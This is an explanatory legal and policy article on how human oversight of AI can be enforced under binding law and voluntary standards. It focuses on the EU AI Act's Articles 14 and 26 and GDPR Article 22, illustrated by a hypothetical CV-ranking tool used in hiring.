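# Enforcing human oversight of AI: binding rules and voluntary consensus standards

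## What human oversight is and what makes a rule enforceable

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system. Examples include a radiologist correcting an AI-written scan report and an engineer retraining a model whose accuracy has slipped. Many laws and technical standards now require or recommend some form of human oversight. The best-known example is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. It requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems, which are those in the categories subject to the Act's main safety duties.

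Depending on the requirement, an organisation that ignores it may be fined, lose a certificate or a customer, or face no consequence at all. A requirement is enforceable to the extent that someone with the power to act can establish a breach and impose a consequence for it.

Researchers tend to define oversight more strictly than people do in everyday speech. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to appoint people, train them and give them a place in its structure. A colleague who notices an odd result by chance is not performing oversight in this sense. The appointed people monitor the system and intervene when they see a risk, whether by correcting one output, halting the process, escalating the case or having the system redesigned. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harms less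 likely and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, applies a similar test. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts oversight as effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes.

### A hiring example

Suppose an employer in the EU with an annual turnover of €200 million buys a CV-ranking tool from a vendor with a turnover of €8 million. The tool ranks 600 applications a day, and two recruiters each spend seven hours a day reviewing its rankings.

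Under the EU AI Act, the vendor is the provider because it developed the tool and markets it under its own name. The employer is the deployer because it uses the tool under its own authority. The size of a fine can depend on their turnovers.

The two recruiters have 14 hours between them for 600 applications, or 84 seconds per application, assuming no breaks and nobody off sick. If the employer wanted both recruiters to look at every application, each would have 42 seconds per application. Whether that is enough depends on the task. The EDPS points out that checking whether a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. Weighing a career against a job description looks much more like the second task.

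### Approval, monitoring and later review

Oversight usually takes one of three forms: a person approves each decision before it takes effect, a person watches and can step in, or a person reviews the results afterwards. If an employer uses AI to screen job applications, what happens to an application that nobody opens shows which form of oversight the employer has.

If a hiring decision waits in a queue until a recruiter confirms the ranking, the recruiter is approving decisions. Baum and Laux (2026, *Constitutive vs. Corrective*) call this a gate, because the process cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution. They count even a routine sign-off as a gate, so a recruiter who clicks "confirm" 600 times without reading a line still fits the definition. Approval is therefore easy to prove, but it can easily become a formality.

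If the tool sends the rejection at midnight unless somebody objects, the recruiters are monitoring with a power to intervene, which Baum and Laux compare to a switch. On a well-known scale of automation levels, a computer that acts once a human approves is only one step below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind at that step. Approval also leaves a record for every case, whereas a recruiter who watches closely and rightly doesn't intervene may leave the same trace as one who isn't watching. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to look at staffing records, logs of which applications the recruiters opened, or how often they overrode the tool.

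If an employer checks a rejection only after it has been sent, that later review can improve how the tool treats future applicants but does nothing for the current ones. The distinction between later review and real-time monitoring depends on whether the decision can still be changed, not on how much time has passed. If an employer holds all its rejections until a Friday meeting, it can still change them then, so Baum and Laux class that review with real-time monitoring.

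The answer also depends on the decision in question. A recruiter may have to approve every interview invitation, while nobody approves the ranking that puts a CV in 412th place, too far down the list for any recruiter to see it.

The EDPS considers the real-time stage the most important because an operator can still act before the output does any harm. That seems right for a single applicant, but some faults are visible only across many cases. An analyst with a month of results can see that a tool ranks one group of applicants lower than another, which a recruiter looking at one CV cannot. Gaube and colleagues call reviewing results across cases systemic oversight. They argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers: real-time oversight, systemic oversight, and a compliance layer that enforces legal and contractual duties.

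Baum and Laux would reserve the term "human oversight" for people who stand outside the decision process and can correct it, and would treat approval as something separate. They note that legal writers often conflate the two. Anyone reading a requirement for "human oversight" therefore has to work out which one its drafters meant.

All three forms are vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on automated systems. For example, a recruiter who accepts a ranking because the tool produced it has in effect let the tool decide. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both experienced readers and novices.

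Employers can also prevent effective oversight. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Client advisers had formal authority to override it. According to the EDPS, heavy workloads, limited training and unclear guidelines made this difficult, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The Polish system would still have met a rule that required only a human with the power to override. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

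### Binding rules and voluntary consensus standards

A binding rule is a legal requirement that applies whether or not the organisation agrees to it. A voluntary consensus standard is a technical document that interested parties agree on through an open, balanced process with a right of appeal. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade makes much the same distinction for products. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2022) explains that under the agreement a "technical regulation" is mandatory and a "standard" is not, although people often confuse the two. Adding to the confusion, people also call a product "the industry standard" when it has simply won the market. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, give the example of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running computations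 on its chips, which one company designed without anyone voting on it.

The US government has a fairly exact definition. It appears in Circular A-119, the instructions on standards that OMB (2016), the White House budget office, issued to federal agencies. A voluntary consensus standard has to come from a body whose process has five attributes:

- Openness: interested parties can take part on a non-discriminatory basis, and the procedures are transparent.
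- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates.
- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives adequate notice of meetings, allows enough time to review drafts, lets participants see one another's objections, and resolves conflicts impartially.
- Appeals: participants can bring procedural appeals and get an impartial hearing.
- Consensus: there is general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections.

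A standard that includes patented technology also needs a policy requiring the patent owners to license that technology on non-discriminatory terms, free or for a reasonable royalty.

These requirements govern how people write the document and don't guarantee that its content is good. A participant who objects that an oversight clause is too weak can lose and have no grounds for appeal if the committee followed its procedures. Balance is also harder to achieve than to require. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) describes membership fees, drafts that outsiders usually cannot see, and a pool of experts who mostly already work in industry. The label "consensus" therefore needs to be checked for each standard.

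ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that jointly write AI standards, tell their drafters to use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation (ISO/IEC, 2021). An organisation can ignore a "should" and still claim to conform to the standard, but not if it departs from a "shall". Drafters keep "must" for constraints that come from outside the document, such as a law, rather than for the standard's own requirements.

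ISO/IEC also insist that every requirement be objectively verifiable, and they ban phrases like "sufficiently strong" as subjective. Oversight clauses run into trouble here. Imagine one that reads "the employer should give reviewers enough time". It leaves the employer free to give them 84 seconds, or eight. Changing "should" to "shall" would not rescue it, because "enough" is no more verifiable than "sufficiently strong". The drafters would need something like "at least three minutes per application", and then the employer in the example would fail at once: 600 applications at three minutes each come to 30 hours of work a day, and the recruiters have 14. (The three minutes are invented, for the arithmetic.)

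### Four questions to ask of any requirement

Whether someone can enforce an oversight requirement depends on whom it binds, what counts as a breach, who can act on a breach, and what the consequences are. Here are rough answers for a statute, a standard to which an outside auditor has certified the organisation, and a company's voluntary public promise.

| | Statute | Certified standard | Company pledge |
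|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Everyone within its scope, willing or not | Organisations that claim conformity or promise it in a contract | The company that made it, and usually not in law |
| What counts as a breach? | Failure to meet the statutory wording, as an authority or court reads it | Departure from a "shall" | Whatever the company's own wording implies, often nothing definite |
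| Who can act on it? | A public authority, sometimes the person affected | The certifier, or a customer with a contract | Customers, staff and the press |
| What follows? | Fines or orders, sometimes compensation | Loss of the certificate, or a contract claim | Bad publicity |

The first row is already difficult to apply in the hiring example because two companies are involved. Requiring the vendor to build an override button does not oblige the employer to hire anyone to use it. The employer's duty to supervise the tool is also of little use if the vendor built it so that nobody can see why it ranked a CV where it did.

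Oversight requirements are weakest in the second row. ISO/IEC prefer requirements that state a result over ones that dictate a design. In their example, a requirement for a table should specify the load it must bear rather than demand four wooden legs. For oversight, the result would be fewer harmful decisions, which is how both Gaube and colleagues and the EDPS understand effectiveness. But testing that on the CV tool requires knowing which of the 600 applicants deserved a better rank, and there is no easy way to find out. So drafters are likely to require things that leave a record instead, such as a named reviewer, a stop button or a log. These are easy to check, but two tired recruiters with strong automation bias can satisfy all of them.

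Documentation narrows this gap a little. In a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions, EDPS (2026) recommends that organisations define their oversight clearly, document it, and make it more formal and robust as the risk to people rises. If the employer has written down who reviews what, and for how long, an investigator can at least compare the plan with what reviewers actually do.

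The third row matters most to a rejected applicant. She is not a party to the certificate or to the contract between the two companies, so an auditor's finding that the employer broke a "shall" requirement gives her no remedy of her own. A statute could give her one by allowing individuals to complain or sue.

Pledges do badly on all four questions. They are also not standards under the US definition, because OMB excludes institutional codes of ethics. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) likewise treats codes of conduct as a separate kind of "soft law" that people sometimes mistake for standards. Its examples include the G7's 2023 code for developers of advanced AI, under which companies can choose to report on their own adherence. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations manage AI, is also voluntary, but the ICC notes that independent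 auditors can verify compliance with it.

The table's columns overlap because a voluntary standard can become binding. ISO/IEC state that a standard obliges nobody by itself but that legislation or a contract can make it obligatory. If the employer's purchase contract requires the vendor to follow a named standard, the employer can sue over a breach of any "shall" in it. Even without such a clause, courts can use a standard to judge what a reasonable company would have done. A "should" may also count. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for the German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, warn that judges and contract partners may conclude that a company knew of a recommendation and ought to have followed it. However, the Ada Lovelace Institute stresses that complying with a standard does not necessarily clear a company that has caused harm, so an employer certified as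 compliant could still lose a discrimination case over the same CV tool.

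## Working out who owes what under the EU AI Act and who can punish a breach

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the two companies in the hiring example. The vendor must supply a tool that people can oversee, and the employer must assign suitable people to oversee it. Neither company can be in breach in December 2026, because these duties do not apply yet.

They will apply to the CV tool because it belongs to a high-risk category. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. Some providers can claim an exemption. The other high-risk group, under Annex I, is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

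### When the duties start

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, the dates moved because technical standards and national authorities were both running late.

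Some tools will escape even after those dates. If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act reaches it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. What matters is when the vendor sold the first unit of that type and model. An employer that buys an unchanged 2026 version of the CV tool in 2029 would therefore owe nothing under Article 26, and the vendor would owe nothing under Article 14. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

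The original Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that was not foreseen in the first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. But a tool from 2026 may never have had a conformity assessment, so it isn't obvious what an authority would compare the change with. If a vendor retrains its ranking model every few months, that may or may not count as a significant change. To find out where it stands, an employer would need to ask when the vendor first sold the tool and what it has changed since.

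### What the vendor owes under Article 14

The 2026 amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, has five paragraphs, and most of their requirements apply to the provider.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. A tool that shows recruiters only a rank would probably fail this requirement, and the vendor could be in breach before any recruiter used it.

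Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. In hiring, the obvious risk is discrimination. If the vendor's instructions call for a proper review of each ranking, a recruiter who confirms 600 of them unread is arguably misusing the tool in a way the vendor should have expected.

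Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The vendor can build them into the tool where technically feasible, identify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both, so it can leave much of the oversight to the employer.

It also gives the instruction manual legal weight. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 13 obliges the vendor to describe the oversight measures in its instructions and Article 26 obliges the employer to follow those instructions when using the tool. If the manual required three minutes per application, the two recruiters could not keep up, and the employer would be breaching a requirement that an investigator can measure. But the vendor writes the manual, and a tool that needs three minutes of review per application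 is harder to sell than one that needs "appropriate attention".

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to spot anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
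- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to these requirements, which predates the 2026 amendment. To counter automation bias, it proposes a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test the people using it. For example, the employer could plant 20 badly misranked CVs in a week's queue and count how many the recruiters correct. Correcting only two would be strong evidence of automation bias, but it wouldn't prove that the vendor had broken paragraph 4, which requires the vendor to enable awareness of the bias and doesn't set a minimum catch rate.

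AESIA recommends counterfactual explanations to help users interpret output. These show what change in the input would have changed the result. For example, a recruiter might learn that an applicant would have reached the top 50 with two more years of experience. This is more useful than a score of 61, and it might also reveal that the tool is penalising a career break.

AESIA considers the last two abilities, overriding and stopping, decisive for how much oversight people really have. They are also the easiest to test, because an investigator can try to move a CV up the list and then press stop. But stopping the ranking would hardly leave the tool in a "safe state" for applicants if it had already queued 400 rejection emails that still went out at midnight.

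Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Suppose other laws allow a stadium to use facial recognition to find banned fans. The stadium may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. Article 12 also requires the system to be able to log who took part in the verification, so an investigator can check the log for at least two names.

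The two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies only if EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate for that use. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so a state that uses the exception widely removes the Act's most precise oversight rule from where it may matter most.

### What the employer owes under Article 26

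Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer's main duty is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This is stricter than requiring only that someone have the power to override the system, a rule that even Poland's job centres would have met.

The list does not mention time. To act against an employer that gives its recruiters 84 seconds per application, an authority would have to argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to do the work. That seems a fair reading, but the employer could reply that Article 26 also preserves its freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the vendor's oversight measures.

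Article 4 sets a weaker training duty, which has applied since February 2025. It covers AI literacy among the staff of providers and deployers, whether or not the system is high-risk. The European Parliament and Council softened it in 2026, so companies must now take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Once Article 26 applies, the employer must also monitor the tool on the basis of the vendor's instructions. If the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority. For example, if an analyst finds after a month that the tool ranks one group of applicants lower without good reason, the employer can't just report the problem to the vendor and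 keep using the tool.

The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so proven discrimination by the tool could qualify. If it did, the employer would have to tell the vendor immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

Several smaller duties will produce much of the evidence in a case. The employer has to keep the logs it controls for a suitable period of at least six months, tell workers' representatives and affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. An applicant who complains after eight months may find that the logs have been deleted. Before the dates moved, a practitioner writing in the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* expected compliance with Article 26 to depend on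 whether an organisation can show how it uses, monitors and logs each system. The practitioner often met deployers who thought all this was the vendor's job.

An employer can also take on the vendor's duties by accident. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs could meet the last condition. It would then have to comply with all of Article 14 for a system it didn't design.

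### Which words an investigator can test

Much of this wording leaves room for argument, but by no means all of it.

| Requirement | What an investigator can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| People can "effectively" oversee the system | What the interface shows, and how overseers do in trials | How many errors they have to catch |
| Overseers can override or stop it | Whether the controls work | What counts as a safe state |
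| Two people verify a biometric match | Two names in the log | Whether the second person judged independently |
| Overseers have competence, training and authority | Training records, job descriptions, past overrides | How much is "necessary" |
| The employer suspends a risky system | The dates of the warning and of the suspension | When the employer had "reason to consider" it risky |
| The employer keeps logs for at least six months | Whether the logs exist | Which logs were under its control |

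"As appropriate and proportionate" is the most troublesome phrase because it qualifies all five abilities in Article 14. A vendor can admit that its tool doesn't explain its rankings to recruiters, then argue that an explanation would be disproportionate for a first screening of applicants. An authority can reject that argument, but it has to give reasons, and a court may disagree with them.

The suspension duty has a different weakness, which is that an employer that never compares results across groups may claim it had no reason to suspect anything. Its duty to monitor should defeat that excuse if the vendor's instructions call for such comparisons, but the excuse is stronger if they don't.

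The open phrases make outcomes harder to predict, especially in the first few cases, but authorities and courts can still enforce them, as they regularly do with words like "reasonable". The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. Harmonised standards are late but may eventually add detail.

### From self-assessment to a corrective order

Under Article 43, the first check on most Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, is the provider's own conformity assessment, with no outside body involved. Providers of biometric systems may choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise, they need an independent assessor. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law.

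After assessing the CV tool, the vendor signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the result. It must keep the technical documentation for ten years and carry out a new assessment if it substantially modifies the tool. The Commission can later require outside assessors for the other Annex III categories. Until it does, nobody outside the vendor has to examine the oversight design before the tool goes on sale.

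National market surveillance authorities provide outside scrutiny. EU market surveillance law lets them demand documents, inspect premises and open investigations on their own initiative. On a reasoned request, the vendor must also demonstrate that its tool meets the requirements, including Article 14, and hand over any logs it controls. This helps investigators a good deal, because a vendor with no record of how it designed for oversight will struggle to answer. The employer's general duty is only to cooperate, so the authority may have to use rosters and logs to work out what the recruiters did.

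Equality bodies, the public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law, can also obtain AI Act documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their own work (Article 77, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke). The authority must request the material from the vendor or employer where necessary. A discrimination investigator could therefore see the vendor's oversight design without bringing a case under the AI Act.

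Article 79 requires the authority to evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If the authority finds non-compliance, it orders the responsible operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within no more than 15 working days. If the operator does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the system. Article 20 separately requires the vendor to correct or withdraw a system as soon as it has reason to think the system doesn't comply.

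Such an order is better suited to fixing a missing override button than an understaffed recruitment team, because Article 79 concerns whether the system complies. The vendor's software may comply even if the employer's two recruiters have no time to use it. To address the understaffing, the authority would probably need to use its more general powers or impose a fine.

All of this depends on each member state having an authority, which should have been in place by 2 August 2025. The European Parliament and Council cited delays in setting up these authorities when they postponed the high-risk rules, but didn't say how many of the 27 states had named or staffed one. The Commission must publish a list of national contact points, where readers can look up a particular country. An authority may be listed without having anyone who can evaluate a ranking algorithm, so a complainant would do well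 to ask how many technical staff it has.

### How large the fines can get

Article 99, which sets the fines, does not mention Article 14. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, which prints the old and amended penalty rules together, lists fines for breaching the provider's obligations under Article 16. Article 16(a) requires providers to ensure their systems meet the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which include Article 14. A provider whose tool nobody can oversee therefore breaches Article 16 by failing to meet Article 14. Article 99 lists the employer's obligations under Article 26 directly.

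The maximum fine for either breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for most companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown SME status.

For the employer, 3% of €200 million is €6 million, so its maximum fine is €15 million unless it is a small mid-cap. Under the Commission's 2025 definition, a small mid-cap has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. With 600 staff, the employer could qualify despite its €200 million turnover if its balance sheet is within the limit, and its maximum would then fall to €6 million.

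The vendor's 3% comes to €240,000, and as a small firm it faces that lower figure, assuming it is independent. In *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, the law firm Freshfields interprets the relevant turnover as the whole group's worldwide turnover. If a group with a turnover of €2 billion owned the vendor, it would lose its SME status and face a maximum fine of €60 million.

| Company | 3% of turnover | Which limit applies | Maximum fine |
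|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, not a small mid-cap | €6 million | Higher | €15 million |
| Employer, small mid-cap | €6 million | Lower | €6 million |
| Vendor, independent | €240,000 | Lower | €240,000 |
| Vendor, part of a €2 billion group | €60 million | Higher | €60 million |

Misleading an authority carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The maximum is €7.5 million for the employer, if it is not a small mid-cap, and €80,000 for the independent vendor.

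These are maximum fines, and a first fine for poor oversight would probably be far lower. Authorities have to weigh how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether the company was negligent, how far it cooperated and any fines other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct. States can also use warnings and non-monetary measures, and each state decides how far to fine public bodies.

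Even so, the maximum fines are oddly distributed. The employer risks up to 7.5% of its turnover for misusing a tool, while the vendor risks up to 3% for building a tool that nobody can oversee, perhaps for dozens of customers. An order to withdraw its main product would threaten a vendor of this size more than the fine.

### When the AI Office takes over

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council also made it the sole enforcer for two groups of AI systems. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that develops the model. The second is systems that are, or form part of, an online platform or search engine that the EU has designated as very large.

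The first group has exceptions, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. Recruitment is not an exception. If the €8 million vendor builds its tool on another company's model, a national authority supervises the vendor. If a large AI developer sells a CV tool based on its own model, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the employer. The AI Office supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same corporate group as the provider.

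Splitting the work this way could slow an oversight case. A national authority might visit the employer, find recruiters confirming rankings they can't interpret, and trace the problem to the developer's interface. The authority would then have to send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, and it may decline if it gives reasons.

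If it does act, it can do more than request documents. It can order a company to give access to its system and explain it, inspect premises, and seal offices or records during the inspection. It can also make a company's promises binding, so that breaking a voluntary pledge to redesign an interface, for example, can be penalised. A company that ignores its decisions faces periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

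The AI Office can also fine a company for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, including those that Article 99 doesn't list. It must publish its non-compliance decisions, including the company's name and any penalty. It has had its powers since 27 July 2026, but can't use them against poor oversight of a recruitment tool until December 2027. It's uncertain whether it will have enough investigators by then, since the amendment requires "adequate resources" but sets no staffing level.

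### What a rejected applicant can do

The applicant in 412th place can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces. The article allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement to complain, including a trade union or a rival vendor. She doesn't have to prove that the tool harmed her. The authority must take her complaint into account in its surveillance work, but it doesn't have to rule on her application, and any fine goes to public funds.

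Article 86 gives her a claim against the employer itself. She can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Losing a job opportunity should usually be significant enough. Critical infrastructure systems are exempt, as are cases where other law restricts the right.

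The employer may object that it made no decision about her, because no recruiter got as far as 412th place. That argument would be weak if the employer sent her a rejection, and somewhat stronger if it never replied. A good explanation would at least tell her whether anyone opened her application, which is often the most useful thing she could learn about the oversight.

Punishing an employer that refuses to explain is less straightforward. Article 99 sets no maximum fine for breaching Article 86, so the penalty depends on each state's own rules. The 2026 amendment did not postpone Articles 85 and 86, but that probably helps her little before December 2027, when the rules that classify a recruitment tool as high-risk start to apply. Even a full explanation doesn't oblige the employer to have a person look at her application again.

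## Using a person's legal right to a human decision

The applicant in 412th place has some protection against a purely automated rejection even before December 2027. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts important decisions that a computer makes about someone without human involvement. Whether or not the software counts as high-risk AI, the article binds the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In the hiring example, the controller is the employer. The vendor usually isn't one, because it processes CVs on the employer's instructions.

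The applicant can act on a breach herself by complaining to a data protection authority. If the authority rejects her complaint, a court can review that decision in full. She can also sue the employer for compensation, although she would have to show that the breach harmed her. The Bremen Regional Court awarded a man €1,000 after an automated credit score prevented him from getting new rental and insurance contracts, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*.

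### How Article 22 works

The Court of Justice of the European Union set out in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision about a person, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

The first and last conditions are fairly easy to meet in hiring. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, give online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision. Most disputes are about whether a decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

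When all three conditions are met, the decision is unlawful unless the controller can rely on one of these grounds:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

The Court describes this as a prohibition in principle, so an employer with no permitted ground breaks the law even if no applicant objects.

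An employer would probably rely on the contract ground. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 accept that automated shortlisting may be necessary when a popular employer gets tens of thousands of applications for a post. The employer in the example gets about 12,000 in a month of 20 working days, presumably for many posts. It would need five recruiters instead of two to spend three minutes on each application, so it is hard to argue that human review isn't feasible. Consent is an even weaker ground, because it must be freely given, and an applicant has little freedom to refuse if she thinks she would lose her chance at the job.

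An employer that relies on contract or consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide at least the same safeguards. Stricter limits apply to using sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

The right to human intervention is therefore a right to a later review of a lawful automated decision. Article 22 doesn't entitle the applicant to a review if a recruiter played a real part in rejecting her, however poor the recruiter's judgement was.

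### The proposed change to the contract ground

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the contract ground. The change would have let a controller rely on it even where a human could have made the same decision, so the calculation about five recruiters would have mattered much less. The proposal is in the data part of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI amendments that are already law.

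The Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the proposal from its first compromise draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups. In the European Parliament, a joint draft report by two committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

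The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position runs to 179 pages, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, and its exact wording is worth checking for anyone planning around Article 22. It isn't law, so the existing Article 22 still applies. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and any part of the text can still change in the negotiations after that.

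### When a score is already the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but citing trade secrecy, it refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

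The Court rejected that last argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court reasoned that if Article 22 covered only the bank's final step, organisations could avoid it by splitting the process in two. The borrower would also lose her explanation, since the agency would have no duty to give one and the bank usually wouldn't have the information to do so.

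The Court imposed no sanction, because its task was to interpret the law for the German court. But its ruling left SCHUFA in a difficult position, because the referring court seriously doubted that the only German provision that might have authorised the scoring was compatible with EU law.

For the CV tool, the ruling suggests checking how closely rejections follow the ranking. If recruiters have invited nobody ranked below 100th in six months, the ranking appears to be the decision, even if a recruiter clicked "confirm" each time. An investigator can check this in the employer's records. But frequent agreement isn't conclusive, because recruiters who read every CV carefully would also often agree with a good tool.

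It's also uncertain how far the ruling applies beyond credit agencies. The case involved three parties, and the Court was concerned about a gap in protection between two of them. That gap doesn't exist when an employer runs the tool itself, because the employer is responsible for both the ranking and the rejection. The employer could argue that only the rejection counts as the decision. The applicant could reply that a human who almost always follows the score adds as little when one company handles both steps as when two companies split them.

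### Getting an explanation

A person can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Article 15 of the GDPR therefore gives people subject to these decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained this phrase in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, available on the free legal database BAILII.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information she later received showed very good credit standing, which didn't fit the refusal. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and in October 2019 a court confirmed that the company had broken the law. The Vienna authority enforcing the decision then concluded that Dun & Bradstreet had already provided enough information.

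In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, which ruled out a complex formula or a description of every step. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that AESIA recommends for recruiters, so one feature of the CV tool could serve both recruiter and applicant.

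A company that claims information is a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't create a blanket exemption for trade secrets. Using the right can still be slow, as in this case, where the customer was in court more than five years after winning a final decision, trying to get it enforced.

German authorities have also fined companies for failing to explain automated decisions. The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) reports in *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) that it fined a financial company €492,000. The company's algorithms had rejected several credit card applicants with good credit ratings, and the company did not adequately explain why when they asked. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and improved its process, and the company accepted the fine. In 2023, Berlin's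 authority fined a bank €300,000 over a similar refusal, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*.

Both fines were for poor transparency, although people sometimes cite them as penalties for leaving humans out of decisions. An employer that automates its rejections and explains them well would not commit the same breach, but it would still need a permitted ground for automating them.

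### What counts as real human review

Under the 2018 guidelines, a controller can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the computer's result without influencing it does not count as human involvement. The guidelines aren't binding, but courts use them, as the Court of Justice did in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

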